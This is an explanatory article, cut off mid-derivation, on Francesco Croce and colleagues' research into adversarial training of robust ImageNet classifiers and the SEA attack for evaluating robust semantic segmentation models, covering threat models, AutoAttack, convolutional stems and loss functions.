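# Francesco Croce's work on robust ImageNet training and robust semantic segmentation

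## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that an attacker computes to make the network give a wrong output. In photographs, these changes can be too faint for a person to notice, yet they fool ordinary image classifiers with high probability. The method attacks the network throughout training and trains it on the attacked images instead of the originals.

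Francesco Croce, Naman D. Singh and Matthias Hein wrote two linked papers on this method, with Croce and Singh as equal first authors of both. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, NeurIPS 2023) examines which changes in architecture and training make image classifiers more robust. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023; published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024) covers models that label every pixel of an image.

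Croce also helped develop much of the set of tools the field uses to measure robustness. As a doctoral student of Hein's at the University of Tübingen, Croce and co-authors developed the AutoAttack test and the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce finished the doctorate in 2023 and then held a postdoctoral position at EPFL in Lausanne. Since October 2025 Croce has been an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland, and is also a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland.

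### Threat models and radii

Whether a model is robust depends on which perturbations the attacker may use, a set researchers call the threat model. They usually assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can add any perturbation no larger than a fixed radius ε.

The size of a perturbation can be measured with different norms. The network receives a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 allows every value to change by up to 4 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Singh and colleagues train only against ℓ∞ perturbations of radius 4/255, but they also test at an ℓ2 radius of 2 and an ℓ1 radius of 75 to see how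 well the robustness carries over to attacks not used in training.

| Norm | Test radius | Size of a 4/255 change to every value | Test radius spread evenly, per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| ℓ2 | 2 | about 6.1 | about 1.3/255 |
| ℓ1 | 75 | about 2,361 | about 0.13/255 |

In the middle column, the ℓ2 figure is 4/255 times the square root of 150,528 (about 388), and the ℓ1 figure is 4/255 times 150,528. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 attackers look weak in the table because the largest change allowed to the ℓ∞ attacker is three times the ℓ2 attacker's limit and more than thirty times the ℓ1 attacker's. One might therefore expect a network that withstands the ℓ∞ attacker to withstand the others easily.

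An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker does not have to spread the change evenly across the image. With an ℓ2 radius of 2, an attacker can change 16 values by 0.5 each, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, an attacker can switch 75 values from black to white, or 25 whole pixels out of 50,176. Few values can change that much, since each must stay between 0 and 1. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) took this limit into account and calculated that the steepest ℓ1 step on an image of random values changes somewhat more than 2ε values on average. For a budget of 75, that would be a little over 150 values, or one in a thousand.

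The sets of perturbations allowed under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 threat models overlap, but neither contains the other if the ℓ1 radius lies between ε∞ and d times ε∞, where ε∞ is the ℓ∞ radius and d is the number of values in the image. Croce and Hein (2021) give this condition in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*. The ImageNet tests use an ℓ1 radius of 75, well inside the range of 0.016 to 2,361 that the condition gives. The same paper reports that a small convolutional network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks was much less robust to ℓ1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the network correctly classified 48.1% of images under ℓ∞ attack at radius 8/255 and 59.8% under ℓ2 attack at radius 0.5, but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attack at radius 12.

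Better training cannot always remove the conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a toy task in which one input feature usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many others are each weakly correlated with it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that feature and cancel it. A classifier that sums the weak features instead withstands the ℓ1 attacker, who cannot change enough of them, but is vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attacker, who can shift them all slightly at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for suitable radii no classifier on this task has an average error below one half across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They acknowledge that real images are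 far more complex, so the proof doesn't establish how severe the conflict is on them.

The perturbation radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, values from the earlier literature that are small enough to keep the true label the same. It describes robustness to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient, and a model that has it may still fail on images that are rotated or have shifted colours.

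### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem. Written as a sum over a training set, it is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon_p} \mathcal{L}(f_{\theta}(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the network f, 𝒟 for the training set of images x with labels y, and ℒ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the radius that raises the loss the most, and in the outer minimization, the developer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible.

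For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an ℓ∞ threat model it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the radius around it.
2. Compute the loss, and its gradient with respect to the colour values. The gradient gives, for each value, the direction of change that raises the loss.
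3. Move every value by a fixed step in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of k steps is used up.

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs each batch of images to attack the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images before attacking the next batch.

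Each attack step in adversarial training takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another pair, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. Singh and colleagues measure training compute by counting these pairs. Fifty epochs (runs through the whole training set) with two attack steps take 150 pairs per image, and 300 epochs with three steps take 1,200. To limit compute, ImageNet researchers mostly train with only one to three steps. For the same reason, the segmentation paper's training recipe, PIR-AT, starts part of the model from a classifier that is already robust.

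Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is good at finding perturbations that maximize the loss. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients.

### AutoAttack

A rough attack may be good enough for training, but in a test it can make a model look more robust than it is. Clean accuracy, the share of correct predictions on unmodified images, is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the prediction stays correct under every allowed perturbation, and computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Testers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This count includes images for which no harmful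 perturbation exists and images for which the attack was too weak to find one. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many failures of PGD to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. Their replacement, APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and can halve it at set checkpoints. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

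The other cause is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. A developer can produce this effect, even by accident, just by multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant, which alters none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

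$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Each s is an output score of the network. The numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the highest score overall minus the third highest. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

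- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and so does not depend on gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety matters because a defence can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to another. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the full ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. On another defence, FAB did not reduce accuracy, but Square Attack alone cut it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

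Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models with deterministic defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one model, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One defence with a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% fell to 0%. Adversarial training held up much better, with the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues going from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture was therefore too optimistic about PGD as a test, but their training method still produced a robust network. The correction could still be substantial on ImageNet, where one adversarially trained model fell from 33.38% to 27.6%.

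RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. They exclude models that randomise their output, have zero gradients or run an optimisation inside each prediction, because standard attacks are unreliable on such models. Singh and colleagues test on the 5,000 ImageNet validation images that RobustBench prescribes. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two models is weak evidence that one is better. AutoAttack is a test for classifiers, so Croce, Singh and Hein had to build their own test for segmentation, called SEA.

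### From classifiers to segmentation

These papers use a version of ImageNet with more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Singh and colleagues compare two kinds of network on it, chosen as opposite ends of current design. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 196 at the usual resolution, and turns each into a vector. A series of identical layers then processes the vectors through attention, which lets each patch draw information from every other. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet, the convolutional network that had long been the default in vision. It applies small filters across the image and shrinks the grid in stages, starting from patches of 4 by 4 pixels. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. Among other changes, Singh and colleagues tried replacing the patch-cutting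 first layer in both networks with a few overlapping convolutions, called a convolutional stem.

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as "sky" or "grass", to every pixel. It usually has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns those features into a map of labels. The backbone often begins as an ImageNet classifier. To ruin the whole map, an attacker must change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more with a single perturbation, which is a much harder optimisation problem than changing one label.

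Measuring the damage is less obvious too. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. It hides failures on small objects, so researchers also report the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they divide the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that belong to the class, or that the model assigned to it, or both:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose a class covers 100 pixels. The model labels 60 of them correctly (true positives, TP), misses the other 40 (false negatives, FN), and wrongly gives the label to 20 pixels outside the class (false positives, FP). The IoU is TP/(TP + FP + FN) = 60/120, or 0.5. If the image has 10,000 pixels and there are no other mistakes, pixel accuracy is 99.4%, although the model has missed 40% of the object. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, where each class's IoU is computed from pixel counts summed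 over the whole test set.

By 2023 researchers had refined adversarial training in many ways, but mostly on CIFAR-10 and with variants of ResNet. It was unclear how much of this would hold on ImageNet, in part because vision transformers hardly work on images as small as CIFAR-10's. The imbalance has lasted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 118 robust models on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100, and 30 for ImageNet. Segmentation was further behind, and Croce and colleagues knew of only a few attempts to use adversarial training there. One team had published models that proved not to be robust, and another had reported some robustness but had not released its models, so nobody else could test them.

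## Training robust ImageNet classifiers

Singh and colleagues made three changes to the usual way of training robust ImageNet classifiers. They replaced the network's first layer, started adversarial training from an ordinary trained classifier (a clean initialization), and distorted the training images much more heavily than most earlier work. They tested each change on small networks, mainly ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters and ViT-S with 22 million, before moving to larger ones. All training used ℓ∞ attacks, usually two steps of APGD, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracies measure robustness to types of attack not used in training.

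### The convolutional stem

The patch stem of a ViT reduces the image to a 14-by-14 grid of vectors in one step, while the convolutional stem takes four steps to produce a grid of the same size. Each step is a 3×3 convolution with stride 2, meaning the filter moves two positions at a time, which halves the height and width of the grid. The side of the grid shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, and in ViT-S the number of values at each position grows from 48 to 96, 192 and 384. A layer normalization and a GELU, a smooth activation function, follow each convolution. Tete Xiao and colleagues (2021) proposed this design in *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* and found that it made ordinary training more stable. Adversarial training is harder, so Singh and colleagues tested whether the design would help there too.

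ConvNeXt starts from patches of only 4 by 4 pixels, so four halvings would shrink its grid too far. Singh and colleagues therefore designed a shorter stem with two 3×3, stride-2 convolutions, which reduce the grid from 224 to 112 to 56, again with a normalization and a GELU after each. This stem increases ConvNeXt-T's computation by 2.9% and its parameters by 0.1%, while the four-layer stem increases ViT-S's by 8.1% and 3.3%, respectively.

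Letting neighbouring filters overlap did almost nothing on its own. With a single overlapping 7×7 filter of stride 4, ConvNeXt-T had an ℓ2 accuracy of 38.4%, against 38.1% with the patch stem. Shrinking the input in two steps, with a 7×7 filter in the first, gave 38.8%. Accuracy rose substantially only when the first filter was smaller, reaching 44.2% with a 5×5 filter and 47.8% with a 3×3. In these runs the new stem started from random weights and the rest of the network from a trained classifier. When Singh and colleagues first trained the 5×5 and 3×3 versions as ordinary classifiers, the difference between them became negligible, and they kept the one that needed less computation. They leave open why the stem helps so much against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

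### Clean initialization and heavy augmentation

The table shows both networks' robust accuracy after each successive change in the recipe. Each cell gives the percentages under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attack, in that order.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, conv. stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 37.1 / 28.9 / 8.8 | 37.6 / 40.2 / 18.6 | 31.8 / 35.5 / 15.1 | 34.4 / 39.2 / 20.4 |
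| Clean initialization added | 41.6 / 42.4 / 18.9 | 42.2 / 42.4 / 19.7 | 39.1 / 34.5 / 12.6 | 44.3 / 47.1 / 23.2 |
| Heavy augmentation added | 46.5 / 38.1 / 14.9 | 47.5 / 47.8 / 24.6 | 39.2 / 37.3 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 47.1 / 25.9 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 | 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 | 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |

Clean initialization raised ℓ∞ accuracy by about 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-T and by 7 to 10 points for ViT-S, even though a clean classifier has almost no robustness itself. Singh and colleagues point out that adversarial training on ImageNet is hard to optimize and whole runs can fail, and that a network with a low loss on unmodified images gets through the first stages more easily. A stronger starting classifier, trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, brought no further benefit.

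The clean initialization also makes heavy augmentation usable. Augmentation means altering the training images at random so that the network does not memorize them. Basic augmentation here is a random crop, and heavy augmentation adds RandAugment (random distortions of shape and colour), MixUp (blending two images and their labels), CutMix (pasting a rectangle of one image into another) and random erasing. Ordinary ImageNet training depends on such methods, but they had worked poorly in adversarial training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2023), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, found that ConvNeXt training diverged unless they left them out. Others had managed by raising the intensity gradually, or by training a large ViT for 300 epochs with a gentler start. Both approaches give a randomly initialized network more time to learn before it has to classify images that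 are both heavily augmented and adversarially perturbed. With clean initialization, the network has already learned the classes, and most of the starting classifiers had also been trained with heavy augmentation. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a randomly initialized ConvNeXt, the run failed.

ConvNeXt-T immediately gained about 5 points of ℓ∞ accuracy with either stem, while ViT-S gained none until it was trained for 300 epochs.

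The convolutional stem has its largest effect on ConvNeXt-T when training uses heavy augmentation. With clean initialization and basic augmentation, the patch-stem and convolutional-stem versions both had 42.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attack. Heavy augmentation lowered the patch-stem version to 38.1% and raised the convolutional-stem version to 47.8%. So part of the nearly ten-point gap comes from a drop that the convolutional stem prevents. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues, which used a patch stem and light augmentation, scored 45.3% under ℓ2 attack and 21.8% under ℓ1 attack. The full recipe with the convolutional stem scores only about 3 points higher on each.

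The stem also helped without heavy augmentation. With random initialization, it raised the ℓ2 accuracy of ConvNeXt-T from 28.9% to 40.2%. The gain was larger in Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which keeps the layout of a ViT but replaces attention with convolutions. Its ℓ2 accuracy rose from 20.8% to 40.0% and its ℓ1 accuracy from 4.0% to 23.8%.

### Where the stem stops helping

The benefit is smaller for larger networks. The next table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the patch stem with a convolutional one, after 50 epochs of training with clean initialization and heavy augmentation.

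| Network | Parameters (millions) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-S | 22 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39 | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

For ConvNeXt-B, ℓ2 accuracy rose only from 48.5% to 50.1%, and this gain required a third convolutional layer in the stem. For ViT-B, ℓ1 accuracy fell from 33.1% to 31.2%. Size may not be the only reason, because the three ViTs started from clean classifiers that different teams had trained with different recipes.

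Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse change on InternImage-T, a more recent convolutional network that comes with a convolutional stem. Replacing it with a patch stem left ℓ∞ accuracy at 47.0% and lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 48.5% to 47.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 25.9% to 24.5%. They take this as further support for the convolutional stem. The drops are in the expected direction but small for a test on 5,000 images. A patch-stem InternImage also still transfers far better to ℓ2 attacks than a patch-stem ConvNeXt-T does, so something else in the architecture must matter as well.

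### What accounts for the headline gain

The paper's most prominent comparison is between its best ConvNeXt-T, which reaches 50.2% ℓ∞ accuracy, and Debenedetti and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T, which reaches 44.4%. Besides the recipe, the two models differ considerably in training compute. The older model trained for 110 epochs with a one-step attack, or 220 forward-backward passes per image, while the newer one trained for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, or 1,200 passes per image.

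To separate these effects, Singh and colleagues ran versions that used less compute. Their count does not include the last column of the table. To get a clean starting point for a small network with the new stem, they had to train it as an ordinary classifier for another 100 epochs, with one pass per image per epoch.

| ConvNeXt-T | Epochs | Attack steps | Adversarial passes per image | ℓ∞ accuracy | Extra clean passes for the stem |
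|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, patch stem | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4% | none |
| Patch stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 46.5% | none |
| Convolutional stem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% | 100 |
| Convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% | 100 |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% | 100 |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% | 100 |

The stronger training attack explains little of the improvement, since training with one step instead of two lowers robust accuracy by 1.1 points and still leaves the network 2 points ahead of the older model. The table's successive rows split the 5.8-point gain into 2.1 points from clean initialization, heavy augmentation and the two-step attack together, 1.0 from the stem, 2.0 from longer training and 0.7 from the third attack step. The last two gains reflect extra compute and make up nearly half the total. The choice of attack also matters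 a little. With two steps of plain PGD instead of APGD, the patch-stem network reached 45.4% robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was higher (72.8% against 71.0%).

The claim of lower training compute holds for the patch-stem network, at 150 passes against 220, if the training of the downloaded clean classifier isn't counted. It does not hold for the convolutional stem at two steps, because the extra clean training brings the total to 250. It's less clear whether this extra training also inflates the measured benefit of the convolutional stem. In the design tests, which left out that training, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem had an ℓ∞ accuracy of 46.2%, slightly below the patch stem's 46.5%, but it already had the full ℓ2 gain. For ConvNeXt-T, the improvement in transfer to other norms therefore comes from the stem, while the one-point ℓ∞ gain may come from the extra training.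 ViT-S gained 4 points of ℓ∞ accuracy from the stem without the extra training.

### Larger networks, higher resolution and a larger radius

ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 56.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks after 250 epochs of training with three attack steps. The previous best was 53.5%, from a ViT-B that Croce had helped to train (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2023, *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*). ViT-B with a convolutional stem was slightly less robust than ConvNeXt-B to ℓ∞ attacks, at 54.7%, but much more robust to attacks not used in training, with 56.3% against 49.4% for ℓ2 and 32.1% against 23.6% for ℓ1. Singh and colleagues therefore don't rank either architecture above the other.

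Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem at the same time in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Under ℓ∞ attack, their ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8% accuracy, and their Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, reached 56.2%. That Swin-B and the best ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues are nearly equal on this measure, differing by 0.12 points, or six images out of 5,000. Under both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attack, the ViT-B with the convolutional stem was more than 8 points better than the Swin-B.

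Singh and colleagues also found that testing at a higher resolution improved robustness without further training. All their networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and all were most robust when tested at 256 or 288. At 256, ConvNeXt-B's robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% and its clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9%. Researchers already knew that ordinary classifiers can benefit from a higher test resolution. For robust classifiers, the higher resolution also strengthens the attack, because a 256-pixel image gives an ℓ∞ attacker 31% more values to change. At the usual radius, the benefit of the extra image detail outweighs the stronger attack. At 8/255, the benefit disappears at a lower resolution, with accuracy under attack rising from 30.4% to 31.0% at 256 pixels, then falling to 27.9% at 320.

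A fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 radius allows less change per value in a larger image, so comparisons across resolutions can be misleading. When Singh and colleagues scaled the ℓ2 radius with image size, the gain from higher resolution almost vanished. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the larger ConvNeXt-L from the same recipe at 224 and 320 pixels, with the ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii unchanged. Its accuracy rises from 47.0% to 56.2% under ℓ2 attacks and from 22.2% to 33.8% under ℓ1 attacks, though much of that rise is probably due to the test being easier at 320 pixels.

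For the larger radius of 8/255, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their trained networks for 25 epochs. ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy and 71.7% clean accuracy. The best earlier robust accuracy was 28.7%, from XCiT-L, a transformer that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained from scratch at that radius for 110 epochs. A ConvNeXt-B trained only at 4/255 already scored 30.4% at 8/255, so fine-tuning added about 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points. The robustness carried over to other datasets after 20 epochs of further adversarial training. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-T reached 50.9% robust accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the small XCiT. On CIFAR-10, the two models were equally accurate under attack, but ConvNeXt-T had nearly 3 points higher clean accuracy.

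### Robust ImageNet classifiers since 2023

These scores are no longer records. In May 2026, a Swin-L from a method called MIMIR led the ImageNet ℓ∞ ranking in the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench. It scored 59.68%, followed by a Swin-L by Liu and colleagues at 59.56%. The six models from Singh and colleagues' recipe ranked between 7th and 18th, and the best of them was ConvNeXt-L at 57.70%. None of the six models ranked above ConvNeXt-L is listed with a convolutional stem. Two of them came from Liu and colleagues, and three more were built on those two.

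The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that clean initialization is a convenience more than a requirement. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, only the networks of Singh and colleagues are marked as using pre-trained weights. Liu and colleagues evidently reached the same ℓ∞ accuracy at the same model size without them, training for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. The benefit of clean initialization is a shorter adversarial training run.

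The largest advance came from more data and bigger networks. Wang and colleagues trained a plain ViT with one billion parameters on DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, and reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ attack, 70.4% under ℓ2 and 46.7% under ℓ1. They made this affordable by splitting the training in two:

1. A long first stage uses images shrunk to 84 pixels a side and an attack of at most two steps.
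2. A short second stage uses full-size images and a three-step attack.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each image to its caption, using a fixed CLIP text encoder, while the attacker tries to break the match. Training took about 35 times the compute that Wang and colleagues list for Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, excluding that model's clean pre-training.

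Wang and colleagues kept heavy augmentation for their ImageNet runs, but did not use a clean initialization or a convolutional stem. When trained on ImageNet alone, their ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5% under a 20-step PGD attack, but after training on 400 million web images, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. Nobody seems to have tested whether a convolutional stem would still help at that scale, and the stem's smaller gains on ConvNeXt-B than on ConvNeXt-T give some reason to doubt it.

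More data alone does not bring this much robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, nearly all without adversarial training, on visible changes such as overlaid geometric masks and shifts of artistic style. On average, models trained on ten times as much data had an attack success rate only 3.2 percentage points lower. These attacks are very different from small ℓ∞ perturbations, but the result suggests that the web images helped Wang and colleagues so much because the network trained on attacked versions of them.

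Singh and colleagues hoped that ConvNeXt with the convolutional stem would become a standard test network for ImageNet, as wide ResNets are for CIFAR-10. This has only partly happened. *Generalist++* (2025), which aims to ease the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, still uses ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet for its ImageNet tests and cites the resources needed for adversarial training on large datasets. It improves on its ResNet-50 baseline by about one point under AutoAttack, much less than the gap between a ResNet-50 and a robust ConvNeXt-T.

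The trained networks have other uses, including as backbones for segmentation models. They very probably also feature in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which shows that a classifier can resist small perturbations and still separate two categories differently from people. The team used an image generator to find pictures that two robust classifiers label differently with high confidence, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They also tested 17 classifiers from the upper part of the RobustBench ranking that had played no part in making the pictures, and the selection rule suggests that these included all six from Singh and colleagues. On average, these 17 agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 81.3% for agreement between participants.

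## Attacking segmentation models: the SEA test

An attack on a segmentation model has to flip most of the labels in an image at once. Croce and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the loss most attacks use, is badly suited to this. Their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs APGD with three other losses and keeps the result that is worst for the model. SEA covers only ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide

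An attack on a segmentation model adds up the loss over all pixels and follows the gradient of the sum. If pixel a has the correct label y_a and the network gives it a score (logit) u_ak for each of K classes, the gradient with respect to the image x is

$$\sum_{a,k} w_{ak}\, \nabla_x u_{ak}, \qquad \text{where } w_{ak} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(u_a, y_a)}{\partial u_{ak}}$$

The weight w_ak sets how strongly each pixel influences the shared perturbation. If p is the probability the model gives to a pixel's correct class, the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit has size 1 − p. The weight is therefore near zero when the model's prediction for a pixel is confident and correct, and near one when it is confident and wrong. This weighting does little harm when attacking a classifier, because the attack is finished once the single label is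 wrong. In segmentation, the pixels that the attack has already flipped keep the largest weights, although making them more wrong gains nothing.

Suppose half of an image's pixels are still classified correctly, with p = 0.9, and half are already misclassified, with p = 0.01. The weights are then 0.10 and 0.99, so the misclassified half accounts for about 91% of the total. An ℓ∞ attack moves each colour value by the sign of the gradient, so only the relative weights affect its steps.

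Two earlier attacks tried to correct the imbalance. SegPGD, which Jindong Gu and colleagues published in 2022, gives correctly labelled pixels weight 1 − λ and wrongly labelled ones weight λ, where λ = (t − 1)/(2T) at step t of T. Wrongly labelled pixels have no weight at the first step. Their weight then grows so that later steps don't undo earlier successes, and by the last step the loss is almost plain cross-entropy. Halfway through, the wrongly labelled half of the example image would still account for 77% of the total loss.

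CosPGD, which Shashank Agnihotri and Margret Keuper introduced in 2023, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by the cosine similarity between the model's output and the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CosPGD}} = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\|\sigma(u)\|_2} \cdot (-\ln p)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks gradually as the model becomes more confident in a wrong class, whereas SegPGD's weight changes abruptly when the predicted label changes.

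### The three SEA losses

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. SEA applies it to the model's predicted distribution q and the distribution e_y that puts everything on the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_y \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + e_y)$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since e_y is zero for every other class, the expression depends only on p:

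$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}} = \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\, p \ln p - (1+p)\ln(1+p) \,\right]$$

This loss can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit has size ½p(1 − p)ln((1 + p)/p), which goes to zero as p does.

| Probability of the correct class | Gradient size, cross-entropy | Gradient size, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
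| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 |

The Jensen-Shannon gradient peaks at p ≈ 0.32, so the attack concentrates on pixels whose predicted label is uncertain. In the half-and-half image, the wrong pixels' share of the gradient falls from 91% to about 40%. Croce and colleagues note that this property would be a defect in a loss for image classification, because a confidently wrong prediction would produce almost no gradient to change it.

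Masked cross-entropy takes the more drastic route and drops wrong pixels altogether:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MCE}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{predicted class} = y] \cdot (-\ln p)$$

Because the masked loss ignores pixels that are already misclassified, it does nothing to keep them that way. They can return to the correct label, re-enter the loss and flip again, so the attack may oscillate. The masked loss also drops whenever a pixel becomes misclassified and leaves the sum, which interferes with APGD because APGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising. The implementation therefore applies the mask only when it computes the gradient.

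The third loss targets mIoU. Because its pixel counts come from the whole test set, an attacker who perturbs one image at a time cannot optimise it directly. Croce and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Let N_s be the number of pixels that truly belong to class s, T_s the number of those that the model labels correctly, and F_s the number of false positives. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{T_s}{N_s + F_s} \;\le\; \frac{T_s}{N_s}$$

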